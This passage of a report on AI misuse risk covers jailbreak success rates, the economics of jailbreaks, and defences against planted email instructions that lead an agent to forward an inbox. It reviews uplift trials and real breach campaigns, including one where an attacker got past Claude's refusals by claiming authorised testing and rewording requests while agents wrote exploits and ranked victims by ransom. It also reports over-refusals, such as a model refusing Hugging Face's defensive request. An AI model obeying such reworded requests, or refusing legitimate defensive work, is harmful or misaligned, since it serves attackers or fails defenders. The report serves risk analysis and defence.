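These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they measure something easier. Gray Swan counts each successful attack, whereas FAR.AI's zeros are for universal jailbreaks, which have to work on three-quarters of all requests in an area. Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests, so a novice inventing their own would probably succeed much less often.

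Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's results. In the November contest, the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, GPT-6.1 Terra would have failed more than 600 times if the contestants had divided their 5.7 million messages evenly among the 26 models.

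Planted instructions also remain a problem. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

### Cheap to try, expensive to find, cheap to repeat

Trying to attack a chatbot takes little effort or money, so many people do it, including bored teenagers. But finding a universal jailbreak for one of the best-defended models can take an expert many hours or cost thousands of dollars. Reusing the jailbreak costs almost nothing, so if a thousand people shared one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost would average $14 per person.

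A novice can therefore use a jailbreak without being good at jailbreaking, but has to get it from someone else, who may keep it private, sell it or report it to the company. Widely shared jailbreaks also tend to stop working, because companies block the exact text. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they adapted the ideas behind public jailbreaks instead of copying them, which takes some skill or a tool that can replace it.

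The damage from a shared jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. A company that runs its own model can start blocking a jailbreak as soon as the company learns of it, and the fix reaches every user at once, whereas a water utility has to protect each old controller separately. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy of the model.

### Defences that don't have to stop every attempt

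Since some attacks will probably always succeed, companies need defences that still help when one safeguard fails. One approach is to use several layers of safeguards. If a model, an input filter and an output filter each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% would get through all three. In practice, an attack that gets past one layer may well get past the next, so the true figure would be higher. It helps if the layers work in different ways, for example with one analysing the text and another the model's internal signals.

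Another defence is to monitor users and ban those who keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the company bans the user after 5% of failed attempts. Each attempt then has a 0.01 chance of succeeding and a 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 chance of leading to a ban. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of success before a ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%

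Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. If better safeguards cut the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of success before a ban falls to 2%, even when the company notices only one failed attempt in twenty. Bans therefore make good safeguards more valuable.

Bans are particularly useful against novices, who learn by trial and error and so produce many failures for the company to notice. An expert who arrives with a working jailbreak may produce none. A banned user can also open another account, and in the first example an attacker would need about six on average. Requiring a payment card or proof of identity makes each new account harder to open, but it also puts off honest users.

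Monitoring also requires the company to examine private conversations, and some users who look suspicious will be novelists or security researchers. If a service with 100 million users wrongly banned one in 10,000, it would shut out 10,000 innocent people. Bans also do not work against people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, or against outsiders who plant instructions and have no account to close.

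The most dependable defence against planted instructions is to limit what the agent may do. The clinic's agent has to read email and sort it into folders, but it doesn't have to send messages to strangers. The clinic can put ordinary software between the agent and the mail server to reject any message to an address outside the clinic. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, the software will block the message. Unlike the model's training, this is a fixed rule that no wording in the email can change. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a similar test, with six models behind the same boundary, in which nothing left the company.

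The programmer Simon Willison has suggested checking agents for three abilities that together allow them to leak data: access to private information, reading material from strangers and sending information out. Removing any one of these blocks the leak. The clinic could also divide the work between two models. The first reads the patient's email but has no tools, and can only choose one of five labels, such as "appointment" or "prescription". The second has access to the calendar but receives only the label. Planted instructions could still make the first model choose the wrong label, but this would not cause a breach.

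Companies often have the agent ask a person before it does anything important. This helps with rare, serious actions such as deleting records. But if the agent asks fifty times a day, people will start approving requests without reading them, and the clinic will depend on its staff's vigilance, as it does with phishing.

Permission limits do little against a jailbreak meant to extract dangerous information, because the answer itself does the harm. They also make agents less useful. A shopping agent, for instance, has to read web pages that strangers wrote and spend its owner's money. The owner can't remove either ability, but can limit the loss by giving the agent a prepaid card with €50 on it.

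## Novices using AI agents to break into computer systems

Someone who has used prompts to get past a model's safeguards, or downloaded a model that never had many, can use it to attack other people's computers. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. An AI agent should give a novice more uplift than a chatbot, because the agent carries out the steps itself.

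### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges involved working through a network, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete break-in. Half the participants could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

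AI made little difference. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and a comparison that small has a margin of error of around 20 points.

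The larger gain for novices is consistent with AI evening out differences in skill, but it may only reflect how easy the chain was. Technical participants probably finished it more often without help, so they had less room to improve.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people basic skills or motivation that kept them going. This matters for risk even if the later steps stay hard, since the number of attacks depends partly on how many people continue when they would otherwise have given up.

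Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither gain was statistically significant. These ratios may understate how much AI helped, because the people who finished with AI could include slow ones who would never have finished without it. Safeguards were mostly an inconvenience. Models refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

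### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved all of them, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

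| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code, with a person watching |
| Newest models | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Time | up to eight hours | under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | almost nobody finished | all solved |
| Cost of the AI | not reported | under $20 for everything |

Better models explain part of the change. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. Since 2024, the length of the tasks AI can manage has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, that length would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 between August 2025 and April 2026.

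That hardly seems enough to turn near-universal failure into complete success, so no longer relying on a person to carry out the instructions probably mattered at least as much. In the trial, people had to understand what the chatbot suggested, carry it out correctly and describe what happened. An agent doesn't need novices to do any of these things, all of which they do badly.

An attacker can also make up for a lack of skill by spending more on computation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge to do this.

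### What RAND didn't test

Neither study gave an agent to a novice. The researchers who ran the follow-up knew how to install Claude Code, how to recognize a stuck process, and that every challenge had a solution. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the program could do the same. They are probably right about practice challenges, since a chatbot can explain the installation, but they could easily have recruited some novices to test this.

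A bigger gap is that nobody was defending the targets. In a real company, staff or software may notice a strange login, disconnect the machine and change the passwords, forcing the attacker to start again. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

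Real defenders should worry about one result from the follow-up, in which a model found what a different model had already achieved on a target and built on it, saving time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may make the next one faster and cheaper, even for an attacker who doesn't know about the first.

Attack-only tests are also becoming too easy for AI models. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change, from KBY Technologies*, reports that two models have now solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute has built, although the institute had planted no flaw in it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 1 December 2026 with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

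### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines what attackers actually do with AI, whereas tests measure what people could do with it. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

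The textbook formula for risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Anthropic adds its components instead. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with an agent and ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. If each component were scored from 0 to 10, the user's intent might score 0, and the model's contribution and the possible damage 9 each. Multiplying these scores gives 0, so the case would be missed, while adding them gives 18 out of 30, which is high enough to attract attention. The same applies to an attacker who has built malicious software but hasn't, as far as Anthropic knows, used it on anyone.

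Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it would be a poor way to estimate losses, because an attack with no chance of success causes none, however much the attacker wants it to work. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't predict whether attacks succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% is not a rise in successful attacks.

An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. When the researchers removed skill from the score, the six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor guide to risk.

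High-risk attackers stood out by using the model after they had broken in. Most accounts used it for preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to help write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The score itself may partly explain the low correlation, because one component is how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker needs less help. The way Anthropic finds accounts could lower the correlation further. If the company mostly notices users who are either very skilled or doing something very alarming, it will miss those who are neither, and skill and danger will look less closely related in the accounts it catches than they really are.

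Guru and colleagues also picked only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. They write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a hand-picked sample can't show that. They accept that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. Careful attackers can use open-weight models, which nobody monitors, so the 832 accounts probably include too few careful attackers.

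### Fourteen companies and a résumé

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the clearest case of a low-skilled attacker using AI agents. The case came to light because he had installed Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner noticed. The owner copied his whole working directory and passed it to the researchers. It held more than 1,000 sessions, with every instruction he had typed and the models' reasoning, and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

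Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker whose instructions were often as vague as "recon this". Claude then worked out which of the target's services were reachable, looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. After each success, it wrote up how it had got in and estimated what the stolen data was worth. In one session, it created a file titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by likely ransom.

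The models' safeguards barely slowed the attacker down. He claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and in all those sessions Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. Most came when he asked how to make money from the data, which legitimate testers rarely do, and he usually got around them by rewording the request. Thousands of security professionals make the same claim honestly every day, and a model can't check it with the client. Anthropic now sends some requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme that verifies users. That might not have stopped this attacker. He was using a copy of a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, so banning the account would have punished the developer, and he had several more installations in his archives.

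He was much worse at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, worried that someone had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The logs contain no sign that he made money from the data.

Fourteen victims is still a lot for someone who apparently couldn't have attacked any of them on his own. The models he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, were at least one generation old when OALABS Research published its findings in June 2026. But the logs came from an attacker who got caught, and we don't know how many people typed equally vague instructions and failed.

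### A hundred companies for $5,000

A larger campaign began on 25 September 2026. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, says that a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The agents ran on DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and used roughly $5,000 of tokens.

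That comes to about $50 per successful break-in but only about $4 per site tried, so the campaign would cover its AI bill if it earned more than $4 per site on average, including the failures. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing, so a hundred of them add up to about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. AI makes it worthwhile for a hacker to spend a day on a shop that no professional would have bothered with, just as it makes it worthwhile for a scammer to talk to everybody.

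The campaign used Cairn, a free, general-purpose problem-solving tool. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026), a researcher at the security company NorForge, explains that a user gives it a starting point and a goal. Several agents then work towards the goal, posting each fact they discover to a shared board, and the user can add hints. Fagerland found more than 20 Cairn control panels that hackers had left open on the internet, and 14 of them seemed to belong to this campaign.

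It's harder to say how skilled this attacker was. The instructions to the agents ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but they outlined preferred tactics. The operation also appears to have chosen targets automatically, checking that each shop had enough traffic and really accepted orders. Somebody had to set that up, even if AI wrote the code, and a complete novice might not have thought of it. One agent, after finding no weakness in a large company's main application, searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, but he was describing the agent's work, which isn't evidence that the human could have done it.

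The attacker made the basic mistake of leaving the panels open, so anyone who found them could read the victims' names, their weaknesses and any passwords the agents had collected. One panel also gave full access to the server where the attacker kept stolen data. A rival criminal could have reused a hundred break-ins without paying for the agents. But Fagerland also found open panels that apparently belonged to legitimate security testers, who had exposed their own clients in the same way, so an open panel doesn't prove that its owner is a beginner.

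Reuters also could not establish how much data the attacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had affected only a separate product-support site. In September, Gambit Security documented greater damage from a similar spree, in which attackers used agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

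### Skilled attackers use AI too

Many attackers who use AI were competent before they had it. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three operations that the security company TrendAI reconstructed from servers the attackers had left exposed.

| What the AI did | What the attacker did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 44 agents handled everything from scouting to written reports | Ran the platform | at least 19 organisations probed in October 2026 |
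| Helped with planning and wrote tools | Led the attack | 24 days in August and September 2026 |
| Only helped write tools and scripts | Did the rest, with years of good habits | at least six campaigns from January to October 2026 |

The operator in the last row was experienced and well organised, and had been attacking network equipment and servers for months with little help from AI. TrendAI found nothing to link the three operations to each other. In the second operation, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its factory password, which a novice could have done.

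The most dangerous account in Anthropic's data also belonged to a capable attacker, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It scored the maximum of 100, although it used only about 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. The group had connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools so that it could run much of the operation and decide what to do next. Building such a system took expertise a year ago, but now anyone can download Cairn for free. An ability that used to distinguish the best attackers has become widely available, much as exploits did when people began to package them.

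States are still behind most of the worst attacks. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believed about three-quarters were linked to states. Those figures predate the autumn's surge in attacks by AI agents, and they count only cases serious enough to reach a national agency. A family business whose web shop is hacked is more likely to have been attacked by a criminal using a Cairn panel than by a state.

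Experts also gain from AI, and it is unclear whether they gain more than novices. An expert with agents can probably do far more damage in a single attack. But there are few experts and a great many people who could type "recon this", so even a small gain for each novice could add more attacks in total.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In September 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted then that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Nine weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

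The attackers mostly use free frameworks built for security testing. The NCSC named ARTEX, the subject of the FBI's warnings, as the most prominent, along with Cairn and four others. The frameworks run on cheap open-weight models or on commercial ones, with access bought from illegal resellers. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker access to use later.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no capability they previously lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks add speed, thoroughness and low cost. TrendAI similarly compares the agents to people looking for unlocked doors, who can now try thousands at once.

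This is good evidence against the idea that AI has made ordinary security useless, but much weaker evidence that novices gain little. The NCSC was comparing agents with what a typical attacker can already do, which includes using hacking tools. Someone who can't use those tools gains a lot from an agent that can, even if every weakness it exploits has been public for years. Novices should gain most when exploiting known weaknesses. A script kiddie used to need somebody else to turn a published flaw into a working exploit, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can now write one on demand.

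Old weaknesses have known remedies, and the NCSC said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them, although later versions might be stealthier. In the Cairn campaign, a typical break-in followed 23 hours of probing, which gave the site's owner time to notice. An expert who knew where to look would have left less time. But many small businesses have nobody watching for attacks, and an agent can attack at night or on weekends.

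Defenders can use agents as well, but they have to be more careful with them. A misjudged target costs an attacker a few dollars, while a defender's agent that mistakes the payroll system for an intruder and shuts it down stops everyone's pay. AI models' safeguards can also get in defenders' way. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the closed model the company first asked for help refused. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, according to Forlini (2026) in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. OALABS Research ran into several refusals while building a program to read their attacker's logs. They argue against stricter refusals for this reason, and because attackers can move to a less restrictive model.

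### Japan's breach reports

The most striking figures on the rise in attacks come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary count of incidents involving unauthorised access, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds the September figure.

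| Period | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month |
| September 2026 | 303 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 |

Companies reported about 10 incidents a day in September and about 52 a day in the first half of October. The total since April was 2,094. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but neither article gives a number.

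A fivefold rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean five times as many attacks. When an attacker breaks into one cloud provider, every company that kept customer data there may have to file its own report. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send email newsletters. If one supplier lost the data of all 200 of its clients, it could account for nearly a quarter of October's 830 reports. Companies also report breaches when they discover them, which may be long after they happened, and alarming headlines probably prompted some companies to look.

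Other features of the count make it too low. It leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, as well as breaches that companies didn't report because they hadn't noticed them. The figure of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people several times.

Even allowing for all this, such a sudden jump is hard to explain without a real increase in attacks, and the timing matches what the NCSC saw in Britain. It's much less certain that novices caused the increase. One operator ran the entire Cairn campaign, which included Japanese shops among its 1,200 targets. A few competent people with agents could cause as many breaches as many beginners, and the commission's totals wouldn't show which had happened.

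## Biological weapons and release thresholds based on what a novice could do

An AI agent can carry out a computer break-in from start to finish, but growing a virus still requires a person to work with living material in a laboratory, which most people have never done. Even so, fear of biological weapons is a large part of why AI developers took novices into account when setting their release thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or withholds a model.

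The argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in ten million would spend months trying to cause mass deaths, and 50,000 people have the laboratory skills to make a dangerous virus. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.005. If an AI model gave the same ability to 100 million people with science degrees, the expected number would be 10. Nobody knows the real figures, but the two-thousandfold increase depends only on the sizes of the two groups.

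There is some historical evidence that skill has been a barrier to biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with biological agents, but nobody is known to have died. The cult later killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Experts don't face the same barrier. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

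The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, discusses the same choice for cyberattacks. Highly skilled groups may gain less from AI at first and may care more about international norms, but they could also do the most harm. Company rules generally have no threshold for these groups.

### How three companies word their thresholds

A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background. OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework have similar thresholds for biology. The cyber thresholds below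 come from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison.

| Company | Biology: whom the model helps | Biology: compared with what | Cyber: what the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | The internet alone, in a 2025 planning trial | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Automate attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
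| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Not named in the threshold | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |

All three biology thresholds describe a fairly weak attacker, but none of the three cyber thresholds does. The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus that a model becomes critical when it helps non-experts carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Microsoft's thresholds do mention low-skilled attackers, and Amazon's mentions moderately skilled ones, but the table shows a looser consensus than the Forum describes. The difference between biology and cyber makes sense, because a user's skill hardly matters once a model can run a whole cyberattack, while a biological attack still requires the user to do the physical work.

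The companies' thresholds also leave a lot to judgement because they depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreement on how much help those words describe. The Forum also leaves open how to count help that is small for each novice but large in total across thousands.

Developers can usually still release a model that crosses one of these thresholds. At CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time conversation filters, limits on who can get an exemption, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its "High" level, and also during development at "Critical". Google DeepMind requires a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before it makes the model widely available.

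### Anthropic's two biology thresholds in 2026

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. The lower threshold concerns how much a model can increase a beginner's abilities.

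Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that already had experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it seems to have made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to meeting the old threshold.

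Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers only loosely relevant to the problem.

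The time saved nearly doubled while the plans remained mostly unworkable, which fits Anthropic's view that the model lacks judgement. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite one. Anthropic would struggle to answer because its policy changed in February. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of an earlier model, explains that the policy now puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, asked Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May.

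Because of these judgements, most users get a restricted version of the model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In August the company cut blocks by about 85% but kept barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)).

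In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026)). A company that watched only for the beginners CB-1 describes would have missed this case, though one case doesn't show that novices are harmless.

### A trial in a real laboratory

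Most evidence about novices comes from written tests, which can't show whether people could carry out the plans they write. In Anthropic's planning trial, for example, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only basic internet resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

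*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that put 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, though half were studying or had studied biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety filters were off, so they couldn't block information the models could otherwise provide.

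Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the middle three tasks.

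| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result, but there were too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

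The secondary results mostly favour the AI group. Its advantage in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025), though one significant result among several comparisons could be chance. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

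After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a tenfold benefit from these models looks very unlikely.

Five of the nine people who completed all three core tasks did so without AI, so unaided novices had some ability, though it was low. This doesn't mean that 6% of beginners could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

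### Knowledge that text doesn't convey

Researchers often use the term tacit knowledge for practical skill that people can't fully write down. For example, a cell biologist can often see that a culture is unhealthy before any measurement shows it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

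Hong's participants seem to have learned some of this from videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, which means they never showed a model what they had done.

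Planning the work was also an obstacle. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded in assembling DNA, where they first had to work out on a computer which fragments and reagents to use. The models often got this wrong and beginners couldn't tell. The AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the others did.

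The result may not hold for long, because a good part of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing materials, which newer models may do much better. Better chatbots would have changed little if the main obstacle had been poor manual skill.

### How soon a null result expires

The UK AI Security Institute found much larger effects when it tested written work. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with AI. The institute checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, which makes it less likely that they only appeared feasible.

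The institute's tests covered models released up to October 2025. By then, the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. They could also find the DNA sequences needed for a design from only a general description, but they still struggled to assemble a complete design. These findings are compatible with Hong's, since AI helped people a great deal with writing down the steps and perhaps slightly with carrying them out.

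Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when several of the models were already out of date. They warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier AI, because models and people's skill at using them keep improving. RAND's hacking trial also shows how quickly such results can become outdated, since an agent solved every challenge soon after people with chatbots had failed at most of them. A biology agent can't do the laboratory work itself unless the user has access to automated equipment, so the laboratory result will probably stay valid longer than RAND's did.

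It would be sensible for a null result to expire when a specified condition is met rather than on a set date. Here, the result should stop counting as reassurance once a model reliably gets the DNA design and the choice of materials right, because those were known points of failure. Developers can test that in days, while another laboratory trial would take months.

In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models that Hong's participants used, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training. The trial doesn't prove that these safeguards were unnecessary, because its result is consistent with anything from the models hindering participants to a 2.6-fold benefit.

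### Arguing that safeguards are good enough

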